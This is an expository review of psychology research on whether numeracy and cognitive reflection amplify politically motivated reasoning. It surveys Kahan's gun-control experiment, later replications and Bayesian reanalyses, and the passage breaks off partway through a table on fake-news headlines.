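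Whether stopping early at an answer one likes counts as motivated reasoning depends on the definition. Kahan's definition concerns the weight people give to evidence, so it excludes these readers, who stopped before weighing the evidence properly. The broader definition that comes from Kunda includes them, because their liking for the answer influenced when they stopped reasoning. So the objection shows that Kahan's explanation doesn't fit his own definition, but it doesn't show that motives played no part.

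A more serious objection is that people could behave this way without wanting any particular conclusion to be true. Someone who expects gun bans to lower crime will be surprised by a table that seems to show the opposite and will check it, just as a shopkeeper recounts the till only when the total looks wrong. The 26-point effect that the researchers had not predicted may be an example of this. They did not measure what participants believed about gun bans beforehand.

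### Equal bias, unequal gaps

Selective checking can produce a wider partisan gap among skilled people even if they are no more biased than anyone else. Suppose that, at every level of numeracy, 85% of readers check a gun table when they dislike the answer it first seems to give, 35% check it when they like that answer, and 70% check a skin-cream table. Suppose also that checking leads to the right answer for 90% of numerate people and 50% of less numerate people, and that everyone who doesn't check relies on a misleading shortcut.

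| Table | Share who check | Numerate readers right, invented (estimated) | Less numerate readers right, invented (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control, congenial | 85% | 77% (79%) | 43% (52%) |
| Skin cream | 70% | 63% (64%) | 35% (31%) |
| Gun control, uncongenial | 35% | 32% (33%) | 18% (27%) |

The invented numbers in the table were chosen to reproduce the partisan gaps that Kahan and colleagues reported, which were 45 points for numerate readers and 25 for less numerate readers. They put less numerate readers too low on both gun tables, perhaps because some of them guessed. The numbers don't establish what happened in the experiment, but they show that the reported pattern doesn't require clever people to be more partisan, or better at deceiving themselves, than other people. Politics can affect everyone's willingness to check by the same amount, and the effect will be most visible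 in people who get the right answer when they check.

### Do numerate people reject the right method, or fail to look for it?

The original data cannot rule out the popular version of the finding, in which numerate readers did the calculation, disliked the result and ticked the other box. A ticked box does not show whether the reader did the calculation.

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave 76 Brown University students a series of problems, some neutral and others on topics such as gun control, affirmative action and anti-bias training for police. Half the students read the figures and chose a conclusion. The other half first had to pick the best interpretation of the figures from a list. For tables like Kahan's, the list contained both misleading shortcuts and the correct comparison of ratios.

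Among the more numerate students, the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was 25 points without the list and 3 points with it, and overall accuracy rose from 43% to 68%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if numerate people used their skill to pick whichever method favours their side, since the list offered them a respectable-sounding argument for either answer. They could recognise the right method when they saw it, even when it supported an unwelcome answer. Among the less numerate students, the gap also fell, from 26 points to 11, but so did overall accuracy, from 28% to 13%. The list seems to have confused them, or given them more ways to be wrong.

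This result fits selective effort better than skilled rationalization, and it suggests a simple remedy for people able to use it. But the evidence is weak. The main analysis included only 55 students, almost none of them conservative, and about a third of the numerate students who saw the list suspected that the study was about bias, which may have made them more careful. There was also no amplification among the students without the list, as the gap was about the same size for the more and the less numerate. With so few people that proves little, but several much larger studies have also found no amplification.

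## Replications of the gun-control experiment

Kahan and colleagues reported a partisan gap in how people read their gun-control tables, which was larger among more numerate people. Most later experiments found the gap, but most did not find that it grew with numeracy. Only a gap that grows with numeracy supports the idea that skilled reasoners are especially good at protecting their opinions. A gap of the same size at every level of skill would mean that politics affects how people read evidence, regardless of how good they are with numbers.

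Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters repeated the experiment in 2017 with 1,596 people and found the amplification again, which they reported in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated*. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, count this as a success but add that a replication by another laboratory would be more persuasive. According to Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Kahan and Peters argue that the effect shows up only in a large sample that resembles the American public, and that the failures came from small convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit, such as students or regular takers of online surveys.

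This was a reasonable reply in 2017. The clearest failure to replicate at the time was Ballarini and Sloman's, whose main analysis included only 55 students. People in convenience samples also tend to be good with numbers. The average score was 5.37 out of 7 in Connor and colleagues' sample, against 3.7 out of 9 on the harder test in the original experiment. If nearly everyone in a sample scores well, there are few unskilled people to compare with the skilled ones.

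### Why researchers disagree about the score

Connor and colleagues list four main attempts to reproduce the result before their own and count all four as successes. One is Kahan and Peters's study. In the others, Washburn and Skitka (2018) tested 1,347 Americans on topics that included health care reform, nuclear power and same-sex marriage, Khanna and Sood (2018) ran three studies on gun laws, and Nurse and Grant (2020) gave 504 Australians a table about climate change.

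Three years later, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one success by an independent team (Nurse and Grant), six failures and three mixed results. Their count leaves out the studies by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood.

New studies explain part of the difference, but the two teams also define success differently. Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect" in their own experiment, but also that numerate people were no more polarized than others. They use the term for the partisan gap itself. They also describe Washburn and Skitka's result in terms of the gap, which appeared among both liberals and conservatives. Stagnaro and colleagues count a replication as successful only if the gap widens with numeracy, so they class Connor and colleagues' experiment as a failure.

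Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, note that Khanna and Sood's sample included no people with low numeracy and was only 17% conservative. Khanna and Sood also did not test how numeracy and ideology interact, so their results can support the existence of a partisan gap, but not the claim that numeracy widens it.

### Experiments in Britain and Sweden

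Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people, most of them British, through an online research platform. They replaced the gun-control table with one about whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants made radicalization rise or fall. They measured political outlook on two scales, one for attitudes to social rank and one for attitudes to individual freedom and the common good.

Outlook affected how well people read the immigration table in a way it did not affect their reading of the skin-cream table, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 on the two scales. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat anything under 0.05 as significant. The p-values for amplification were 0.72 and 0.87, far from significant.

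This is weak evidence against amplification, however. The researchers had planned for 1,600 people and could afford fewer than half of them. Their numeracy test was also a poor predictor of who could solve the table. Participants who scored above average got 46% of tables right, and those who scored below average got 40%. A group that is barely better at the task would show little extra political bias even if skill does amplify it.

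Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 people in Sweden a table on refugees and crime. According to Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, participants were right 69% of the time when the answer suited their views and 51% of the time when it did not. The gap was smaller among more numerate people, whereas motivated numeracy predicts a larger one.

Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, tested 1,211 Swedes, including 203 students from a pilot study, on two political tables. One showed that crime fell in communities that took in refugees. The other showed that companies with gender quotas performed worse. People who thought of themselves more as Swedes than as world citizens were 14 percentage points less likely than others to read the refugee table correctly. People who put equality in the labour market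 ahead of employers' freedom to choose were 13 points less likely to read the quota table correctly. In each comparison, the two groups did equally well on a table about skin lotion.

Strömbäck and colleagues conclude that numeracy reduced the bias on refugees and increased it on quotas, but their regressions don't establish either claim. Their coefficients imply that the gap between the two ends of the refugee scale was 35 points among people who answered one of the seven numeracy questions correctly, and 19 points among people who answered five correctly. On quotas, the gap grew from about 12 points to about 27. Each change has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Stagnaro and colleagues call this study mixed, but it would be more accurate to say that it shows no clear effect of numeracy on either topic.

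Another limitation of the design is that every participant saw a refugee table in which crime fell and a quota table in which profits fell. Unlike Kahan and colleagues, Strömbäck and colleagues did not swap the column headings, so they had to rely on the skin-lotion table to show that the groups were equally good at arithmetic.

### Covid tables

In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) used divisive topics from the pandemic. They tested 1,500 Americans in the last days of October 2020, just before the presidential election. Each participant read one skin-cream table and one Covid table, which was about masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects, the drug hydroxychloroquine or the symptoms of the disease. The Covid tables used the same four numbers as the original experiment.

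Democrats and Republicans did equally well on all four political topics. With the topics combined, people were no more likely to be right when the answer suited their party, and numeracy did not change that. But because the experiment found no partisan gap, it is a poor test of whether numeracy widens one. The researchers may also have guessed wrong about which side would like which answer. They expected Democrats to welcome evidence of vaccine side effects, because Kamala Harris had said that she would be wary of a vaccine that the Trump administration rushed out. Scepticism about the vaccines later became associated with conservatives.

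The researchers included the symptoms table because it was not political. It compared how common a dry cough was among Covid patients and flu patients. When the table showed that the cough was more common with Covid, 84% of participants read it correctly. When the researchers swapped the headings, so that the same numbers showed the opposite, 91% misread it. Most people misread these numbers in the original experiment, so it seems unlikely that 84% of Maguire and colleagues' participants did the arithmetic. Most of them probably answered from their existing belief that Covid causes a dry cough, which they had heard for months. This belief, which both parties shared, changed accuracy by about 75 percentage points, far more than politics did in any of these experiments.

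Chung and colleagues asked 3,050 Americans about mask mandates in May 2021, when Republican governors were lifting the mandates. They offered two-thirds of the participants a dollar for reading the table correctly. The figures below are their estimates for people who answered about one of six numeracy questions correctly ("less numerate") and people who answered between four and five correctly ("more numerate").

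| Group | Right when uncongenial | Right when congenial | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate, unpaid | 41% | 45% | 4 points |
| More numerate, unpaid | 34% | 49% | 15 points |
| Less numerate, paid | 40% | 39% | -1 point |
| More numerate, paid | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

The gap was wider among numerate people, by about 12 points without payment and 10 with it. Only the difference in the paid group was significant (p = 0.023, against 0.073 in the unpaid group). The researchers had said in advance that they would test for amplification in the unpaid group, so they report not finding it, and Stagnaro and colleagues list the study as a failure. That is fair given the planned test, but it understates the evidence, because the widening was about the same size in both groups and the paid group gave the clearer result because it had twice as many participants.

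The unpaid group is also the only one here in which numerate people did worse than others on uncongenial tables (34% against 41%), as in the popular version of the finding. That difference disappeared when a dollar was at stake, and it could easily be due to chance.

Half of the participants answered the numeracy questions before they saw the mask table, and the other half answered them afterwards. The partisan gap appeared only among those who saw the table first. Perhaps the arithmetic problems made people more inclined to calculate, in which case measuring numeracy at the start of a survey may weaken the effect under study.

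### The results side by side

The table leaves out studies that produced no single answer, which come after it.

| Study | People and topic | Partisan gap? | Wider among the more numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and Peters, 2017 | 1,596 Americans; gun control | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman, 2017 | 55 students; several topics | Yes, about 25 points | No |
| Khanna and Sood, 2018 | Americans; gun laws | Yes | Not tested |
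| Washburn and Skitka, 2018 | 1,347 Americans; four or more topics | Yes | Connor and colleagues count it as a success |
| Nurse and Grant, 2020 | 504 Australians; climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues, 2020 | 746 people, mostly British; immigration | Yes | No |
| Strömbäck and colleagues, 2021 | 1,211 Swedes; refugees and gender quotas | Yes, 14 and 13 points | No clear effect |
| Lind and colleagues, 2022 | 1,015 Swedes; refugees and crime | Yes, about 19 points | No, narrower |
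| Maguire and colleagues, 2022 | 1,500 Americans; Covid | No | No |
| Chung and colleagues, 2022 | 3,050 Americans; mask mandates | Yes, about 9 points unpaid | Leaned that way |
| Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023 | 2,355 Americans; five topics | Yes, 9 points | No |

The gap appears in almost all the replications, which cover the United States and Europe and topics from refugees to taxes. In most of them, it is smaller than the 25 to 45 percentage points in the original experiment.

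Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the original experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, using an analysis plan they had published beforehand. Maguire and colleagues, whose team includes some of the same people, cite it as a failure to find amplification, while Stagnaro and colleagues call its results mixed. Stagnaro and colleagues also call the results of Guay and Johnston (2022) mixed. That paper examined whether liberals and conservatives differ in how much politics biases their reasoning.

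In the third replication, *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave 1,000 American adults the gun-control or skin-cream problem. Before seeing the data, participants used a slider to rate how much they thought gun control would increase or decrease crime, or how much a new skin cream would increase or decrease rashes. Yu and Opfer found no amplification when they sorted people by party and ideology, but they did find it when they sorted people by their slider answers. So numerate people may have relied more on their own opinion about guns without being more loyal to a party. However, the researchers had already collected 429 responses when they registered their plan, and more than half of their participants were Democrats.

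### Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand's test on a representative sample

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to answer Kahan and Peters's objection about samples. In January 2022 they surveyed 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by randomly sampling American households rather than accepting volunteers. Before the study, one of the original authors agreed that the panel was representative enough to meet the objection. Stagnaro and colleagues also published their analysis plan in advance.

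The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Earlier testing had shown that all five divided Democrats from Republicans. Participants gave their position on the topic and took a nine-question numeracy test. Then they read about a study comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not, and had to say whether the policy had raised or lowered an outcome such as gun deaths. The study's results table contained the same four numbers as the one in the original experiment, and the researchers randomly varied which answer was correct.

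People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics (p < 0.001). More numerate people were also more accurate, by almost the same amount whether the answer was congenial (coefficient 0.111) or uncongenial (0.110). The interaction between numeracy and congeniality was 0.002 (p = 0.94). In the original experiment, most of the gain from numeracy was on tables with congenial answers.

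The same was true for each side separately. The interaction was 0.006 among liberal Democrats (p = 0.879) and -0.001 among conservative Republicans (p = 0.999).

On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the pattern was reversed. People who scored below the median on numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics (p = 0.001), while people above the median were only 2 points more accurate (p = 0.806). The interaction was negative (-0.11) but not significant (p = 0.089), so it doesn't show that numeracy protects people from bias about guns. Taxation was the only topic on which the gap looked wider among numerate people, and that result was not significant either (p = 0.069). On the other three topics, the p-values were all above 0.3. With five topics tested, two nearly significant results in opposite directions are not very surprising.

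These results also go against the science comprehension thesis, which predicts a narrower gap among numerate people. Numerate people were better at reading tables by the same amount whether they liked or disliked the results, so the gap stayed the same. More education in arithmetic might therefore make both parties more accurate without bringing them closer together.

An equally wide gap at all levels of numeracy is also hard to explain by selective effort, which predicts a wider gap among numerate people. The gap among less numerate people must have another cause. One possible cause, suggested by Maguire and colleagues' dry-cough result, is that people who can't solve the table answer with what they already think, which will be right more often when the correct answer fits their views.

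Stagnaro and colleagues tested the role of prior opinion by adding to their model whether the correct answer agreed with the position participants had given at the start. People were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be right when it did (p = 0.014). Political identity still had an effect of 8.1 points. Numeracy did not change the size of either effect. Unlike Yu and Opfer, Stagnaro and colleagues found no sign that more numerate people relied more on their earlier opinions (p = 0.801).

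This replication fully answers Kahan and Peters's two complaints, which concerned sample size and representativeness, and one of the original authors had accepted the panel beforehand. A defender of the original study could still point to smaller differences. The researchers spread their participants over five topics, so only about 470 people read the gun-control table, slightly fewer than the roughly 555 who read one in 2013. Participants took the numeracy test before seeing the table, an order that removed the partisan gap in Chung and colleagues' experiment. Nine years had also passed, during which American politics changed a good deal.

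None of these explanations seems enough to defend the claim that the partisan gap grows with numeracy. The order of the questions did not remove the gap in this experiment, so it is unclear why it would have removed only the gap's growth with numeracy. The small gun-control group makes that one result uncertain, but the identity-protective account applies to any fact that has come to signal group membership, and the researchers chose the other four topics because they divide the parties. If the gap grows with numeracy only for concealed handguns in 2013, the effect does not describe skilled reasoners in general.

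### Payment

Paying people for correct answers is one way to find out why they give wrong ones. A conservative might work out that a gun ban lowered crime but give the opposite answer to support his side. Researchers call this motivated responding, and a small reward for the correct answer should discourage it. If he misread the table instead, the reward can help only by making him work harder, so researchers must offer it before he reads the table.

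To test for motivated responding, Khanna and Sood announced a reward after showing people the numerical problem. According to Chung and colleagues, the reward reduced the partisan gap among opponents of concealed carry, who are mostly liberal, but not among its supporters.

Chung and colleagues announced their one-dollar payment beforehand. Accuracy was about 42% with or without it. The gap shrank by 5 or 6 points among both less and more numerate people, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. In an unplanned analysis by politics, payment seemed to reduce the gap by 24 to 30 points among conservatives but increase it by 15 among numerate liberals. That is nearly the reverse of Khanna and Sood's result, so probably neither pattern is reliable.

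Earlier experiments had found that payment narrows the gap between the parties when people have to recall facts, such as how the economy has done. It makes sense that the table task gave a different result. Payment can get people to admit what they know, but it does not teach them to compare ratios, and people who are satisfied with a wrong answer don't know they will lose the money.

### Time pressure and easier numbers

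Strömbäck and colleagues limited half of their participants to 45 seconds per table. The median time fell from 56 seconds to 32, and accuracy dropped by about 18 points on the refugee table and 7 or 8 on the quota table. The partisan gap was slightly smaller under time pressure on both topics, but not significantly so. Time pressure should have widened the gap if people were falling back on gut feeling because they lacked time, and clearly narrowed it if they were using the time to reason their way to a favoured answer, but it did neither.

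Gustafsson and colleagues describe an American team's attempt in 2020 to shrink the gap with simpler numbers. An easy table might show outcomes of 20 against 10 in one group and 15 against 15 in the other, while a difficult one might show 25 against 7 and 32 against 18. People did better on the easy tables, but the gap was nearly as wide. More numerate people were more accurate, but the gap was no wider among them.

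Selective checking does not explain the gap on the easy table, because both shortcuts lead to the right answer there, unlike on the original table. Along the top row, 20 is more than 10, and down the left column, 20 is more than 15. A reader who dislikes that first impression and checks it will find that it was correct. Some people must therefore have guessed in line with their opinions, or seen the right answer and refused to give it.

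### Help with the ratios

The task is hard because people have to realise that they must compare ratios, so several researchers have tried to help participants with part of it. Ballarini and Sloman gave students a list of possible interpretations, which helped the numerate ones but confused the others.

Gustafsson and colleagues tried two simpler kinds of help in Britain. They showed non-Muslim participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support for Islamic extremism. They measured political outlook with a questionnaire on deference to authority, conservatism and attachment to tradition. Participants solved the problem once without help and then saw it again with help. In the first experiment, with 974 people, a text explaining how to calculate the ratios reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the researchers put the percentages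 into the table, and the bias fell substantially.

Telling people how to do the sum helped much less than doing it for them. In the original skin-cream table, a reader given the percentages would only have to see that 75% of treated patients improved, against 84% of untreated ones. Most people can do that, and it leaves little room for their opinions to affect the answer. Seeing the same problem twice might have helped a little by itself, but participants did so in both experiments, so it cannot explain why percentages worked so much better than instructions.

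Yu and Opfer replaced the table with two horizontal lines, one above the other, for cities with a gun ban and cities without one. The part of each line that stood for a decrease in crime was green, and the part that stood for an increase was red. Because the lines were equally long, readers could compare the proportions by eye and ignore that one group contained far more cities. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with tables. Average accuracy over both formats was close to 50%, which implies about 37% with tables and 64% with lines.

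The coloured lines made people better at reading the data but not noticeably less biased, since they helped as much with skin cream as with guns, and as much when the answer was welcome as when it was not. Gustafsson and colleagues' percentages seem to have improved accuracy and reduced bias, perhaps because a percentage leaves even less to interpret than a coloured line. Neither team's results suggest that people were determined to reach a favoured conclusion whatever the evidence looked like.

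An experiment by Dieckmann and others, which Gustafsson and colleagues also describe, had a similar result with a different task. Participants read a forecast that a law letting citizens carry concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults, then said which numbers in that range were most likely. Supporters of gun rights tended to favour the higher numbers, while other participants tended to favour the lower ones. The bias was much smaller when the researchers added a graph showing that the middle of the range was most likely.

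### Searching for information first

Connor and colleagues hoped that people would read a table more fairly if they had just researched both sides of the issue. Participants had to spend ten minutes researching either medical treatments or immigration policy, depending on which table they were about to see. Half searched however they liked, and the other half used rbutr, a website that links articles to other articles disputing them.

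The two groups did equally well, though several people reported that rbutr was confusing or broken. Overall, participants got 43% of tables right, close to the 41% in Kahan and colleagues' experiment, where nobody did any research. The comparison is rough because the experiments were run in different countries and on different topics. Connor and colleagues also had no group that read the table without searching first, so they can't say whether searching reduced the partisan gap.

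Their participants, unlike Kahan's, had ten minutes to collect arguments for their own side before they read the table. If numerate people polarize because they are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe, this was a good opportunity for them to do it. Yet the gap between numerate people on opposite sides was no wider than the gap between less numerate people.

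## Cognitive reflection: loyalty to a group or trust in prior beliefs

Most people hear what a study found about gun laws or the climate and decide whether to trust it without ever seeing the data. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, tested whether reflective people make that decision in a more partisan way. He ran the experiment in July 2012, nine months before the gun-control experiment, with 1,750 American adults recruited by YouGov to resemble the population.

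Participants first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which most people find hard. 13% solved the bat-and-ball problem, and the average score was 0.65 out of 3. Kahan then asked them to rate, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is.

Before answering, everyone read that psychologists believe the test measures these qualities. One randomly chosen group read nothing else. A second group also read that, in a recent study, people who accept the evidence for climate change had scored higher than sceptics, which would make believers more open-minded. The third also read about a recent study, but in their version sceptics had scored higher. The table shows average agreement that the test is valid.

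| What participants read | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Only that psychologists trust the test | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Climate sceptics score worse | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Climate sceptics score better | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Each side trusted the test more when the results made its own members look good, and to about the same degree. This symmetry mattered to Kahan because some psychologists had argued that conservatives are more closed-minded. Conservatives also did no worse on the test. Republicans scored slightly higher than Democrats (0.66 against 0.52), and self-described conservatives scored slightly lower than self-described liberals (0.67 against 0.75), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

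### Amplification in one message out of two

Kahan tested whether reflection widened the split by comparing people who got no questions right, about 60% of the sample, with people who got two right. Only a fifth of the sample got two or more right.

Among people who read that sceptics score better, low scorers in both parties judged the test similarly, while high scorers divided along party lines. The gap between the parties in the chance of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points wider among high scorers, with a margin of error of 19 points. Among people who read that sceptics score worse, both low and high scorers divided sharply by party, and the gap was 8 points wider among high scorers, with a margin of error of 11.

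The experiment therefore found amplification after one message and no clear sign of it after the other. Kahan reports both results, but in the abstract he writes only that the most reflective people were the most likely to show ideological bias. A later review, *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, cites the experiment as catching people "in the act" of using advanced reasoning to support their side.

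The overall statistical evidence is also a little weaker than Kahan reports. He writes that letting the effects vary with reflection improved his model with p = 0.01, but the chi-squared he gives, 12.64 on six degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.049. The interaction among participants who read that sceptics score better is clearer, at p < 0.01.

Kahan's explanation is that reflective people are less likely to misunderstand the question. People who don't grasp what a test result implies about their side have no reason to resist it. On this account, the motive could be equally strong in everyone, and skill would only help people notice when to act on it. But when low scorers were told that sceptics score worse, they understood this well enough to split over it, so it is unclear why they would not have understood the opposite message.

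Another difficulty is that, unlike reading the gun-control tables, deciding whether the test measures open-mindedness is a matter of judgment, so nobody can mark the participants right or wrong. In *Motivated system 2 reasoning*, a Cultural Cognition Project blog post about the paper, Kahan wrote that he does not think the test measures open-mindedness. In his view, then, the participants who doubted it had reached the right conclusion, if perhaps for a bad reason.

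### When distrusting a study is sound

Kahan took the participants' changing verdicts as evidence of loyalty to a group. But the objection that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raise in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, that party and prior beliefs go together, applies here too. A liberal in Kahan's experiment probably both identifies with a side that accepts climate change and thinks the evidence for it is strong. If she reads that the people who reject this evidence are the open-minded ones, the claim offends her group and conflicts with what she already believes. Swapping the message changes both how it treats her group and how well it fits her beliefs.

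You can reasonably doubt a source because it contradicts what you know. If a bathroom scale gives your weight as 20 kilos, you conclude the scale is broken. The same reasoning applies to studies, and Bayes' rule shows how much doubt is justified.

Suppose a reader thinks a study of a gun ban has a 70% chance of being sound. A sound study gives the true answer, and an unsound one gives either answer at random. From earlier reading, she is 80% sure that the ban lowers crime. Then she learns the study found that the ban raises crime.

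- A sound study would give this result only if the ban really does raise crime, which she thinks 20% likely. The chance that the study is sound and gives this result is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
- An unsound study would give this result half the time. The chance that the study is unsound and gives this result is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- The probability that the study is sound, now that she knows its result, is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.15), or 0.48.

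Another reader is only 20% sure that the ban lowers crime. For him the first figure is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the probability that the study is sound is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.15), or 0.79. The two readers began with the same opinion of the study and now differ by 31 percentage points, though neither cares which answer is true.

The difference depends heavily on how confident people were at the start. The table repeats the calculation for pairs of readers who hold opposite views with equal confidence.

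| How sure each reader was | Study is sound, for the reader who expected lower crime | Study is sound, for the reader who expected higher crime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 74% | 9 points |
| 80% | 48% | 79% | 31 points |
| 95% | 19% | 82% | 63 points |

So if reflective people hold the firmer views, an experimenter who sorted these readers by party would see amplification.

People can also doubt a study and still learn from it. The reader who was 80% sure that the ban lowers crime should go from a 20% to a 59% chance that it raises crime after hearing the result, even though she now thinks the study is more likely unsound than sound. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a similar result from a 1987 experiment by Kunda. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease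 in women, yet they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A researcher who had asked only about the quality of the research would have concluded that they were resisting the news.

This defence applies to judgments about whether to believe a study, but not to misreading one, as many people did with the gun-control table. A reader can understand what the figures show and still attribute them to a bad study. Similarly, judging whether an argument is well made shouldn't depend on whether one likes its conclusion. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

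### What remained after measuring prior beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand ran three studies with the usual design, but also measured participants' prior beliefs about the facts. This let them see how much party still mattered among people with the same prior beliefs, and whether it mattered more for better reasoners.

People's political identity still affected their reasoning after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs, so those beliefs don't fully explain the partisan gap. But the researchers found no evidence that the effect of identity was larger among better reasoners. The effect of prior beliefs did increase with reasoning ability, fairly consistently.

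If better reasoners rely more on their prior beliefs when they judge a study, they may be applying Bayes' rule more faithfully, or they may be overconfident. An experiment that measures only the size of the effect can't show which. The finding need not conflict with Stagnaro and colleagues' later result that more numerate people did not rely more on their earlier opinions, because those participants had to read a table, a task in which prior opinions don't help.

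Measuring prior beliefs does not completely settle the argument with Kahan. A single rating captures a person's factual beliefs only roughly, so some of the apparent effect of party may come from beliefs the rating missed. But if people adopted their prior beliefs out of loyalty, holding those beliefs constant hides part of loyalty's effect. Kahan's defenders can fairly say that this makes his theory look weaker than it is. They would still need evidence that loyalty influences the beliefs of reflective people more than those of other people, and these studies don't provide it.

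### Comparing people with an unbiased reader

To find out whether skilled people rely too much on their prior beliefs, we need to know how much they should rely on them. *Bayesian or biased?* calculated what an unbiased reader with the same prior beliefs would conclude and compared participants' conclusions with that.

The researchers showed 501 Americans 16 political statements taken from fact-checking websites. Half would please Democrats if true and half would please Republicans, and half of each kind were true. One true statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. A false one was that only 10 cents of every dollar given to the Clinton Foundation goes to charitable causes. Participants rated the chance that each statement was true, from 0 to 100, and then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two-thirds of the time. After seeing all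 the statements, they rated each one again.

Suppose someone gives a statement a 60% chance of being true and then sees the signal TRUE. The signal is twice as likely to appear if the statement is true than if it is false, so Bayes' rule doubles the odds from 3:2 to 3:1, or 75%. A person who answers 80% has moved 5 points too far.

People who scored higher on a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. The correlation between score and distance from that answer was small (-0.20), and it was weaker and not statistically significant when the researchers measured distance as a ratio instead of a difference. Less reflective people's answers might simply vary more from one rating to the next, so the researchers repeated the study with the signals hidden. Reflection then made no difference to how close people came to the Bayesian answer.

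High scorers on cognitive reflection came closer to the right answer than low scorers after both politically welcome and unwelcome signals. Low scorers moved too far towards unwelcome signals and not far enough towards welcome ones, as if biased against their own side. High scorers moved less far after unwelcome signals and further after welcome ones. This interaction between reflection and the signal's political slant was statistically significant, as amplification would predict. Without a benchmark, an experimenter would have mistaken the high scorers' greater accuracy for partisan bias.

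Kahan could object that motives affect how much weight people give to evidence, and the researchers had fixed that weight by announcing how accurate the signals were. So they ran a second study in which 1,004 people knew only that the signals were right more often than not. After each signal, participants estimated how accurate the signals were in general, and the researchers used that estimate to calculate the answer each person should have reached. Someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true and then sees TRUE should move to 90% if she thinks the signals are right 80% of the time, but only to 74% if she thinks they are right 55% of the time.

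Reflective people were again closer to the benchmark, by about the same small margin. Almost everyone changed their minds less than their own estimates implied they should. This shortfall was smaller among high scorers, by about 1.5 points for each extra correct answer after welcome signals and 0.5 points after unwelcome ones. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern appears to fit magnified bias. However, the highest scorers responded about equally to welcome and unwelcome signals.

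In the second study, participants also rated whether each signal was accurate, and the researchers could use these ratings to reproduce Kahan's pattern, in which the most reflective people are the most politically divided about new information. The same people's final beliefs were closest to the benchmark. The two results are compatible because unbiased readers with different prior beliefs should also disagree about whether a signal is accurate. If you are 90% sure that a statement is true and you get a FALSE signal from a source that is right two-thirds of the time, there is only an 18% chance that this signal is right.

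The second study's benchmark uses people's own estimates of accuracy, so it includes any bias in those estimates and can't detect a partisan who adjusts them to suit. The first study doesn't have that weakness, and its results agree with the second's. A more serious weakness is that none of the statements concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control or affirmative action. On those two issues, Taber and Lodge found in 2006 that politically knowledgeable people became more extreme after reading arguments. They had no benchmark, so it is hard to say how much of the change was bias. But skill may still help people defend their side on a few divisive issues, and a test with 16 lesser-known statements would not detect this. Answering 16 similar questions in a row may also help able people notice the rule they should be following.

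### False and slanted headlines

News is a stricter test of the popular idea that clever people talk themselves into believing what suits them, because some of the news that suits them is false. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) surveyed 1,973 Americans in June 2018 for *Beyond "fake news"*. About half came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest from Lucid, a survey service whose sample matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region.

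Participants saw 30 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Ten were false, ten were true, and ten were what the researchers call hyperpartisan, meaning that they described a real event in a misleading way. According to one hyperpartisan headline, Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox and prosecutors had used them against him within two hours. Some participants judged whether each headline described a real event accurately and without bias, and others said whether they would share it.

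The table shows how scores on the reflection test correlated with judging a headline accurate. A negative number means that more reflective people were less inclined to believe the headline. The researchers labelled people "Democrats" or "Republicans" according to whether they preferred Hillary Clinton or Trump as president.

| Headline | Democrats, Mechanical Turk | Democrats, Lucid | Republicans, Mechanical Turk | Republicans, Lucid |
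|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own side, false | -0.36 | -0.21 | -0.35 | -0.11 |
| Own side, hyperpartisan | -0.04 | -0.10 | -0.21 | -0.20 |
| Own side, true | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Other side, false | -0.32 | -0.20 | -0.50 | -0.23 |
| Other side, hyperpartisan | -0.26 | -0.25 | -0.32 | -0.15 |
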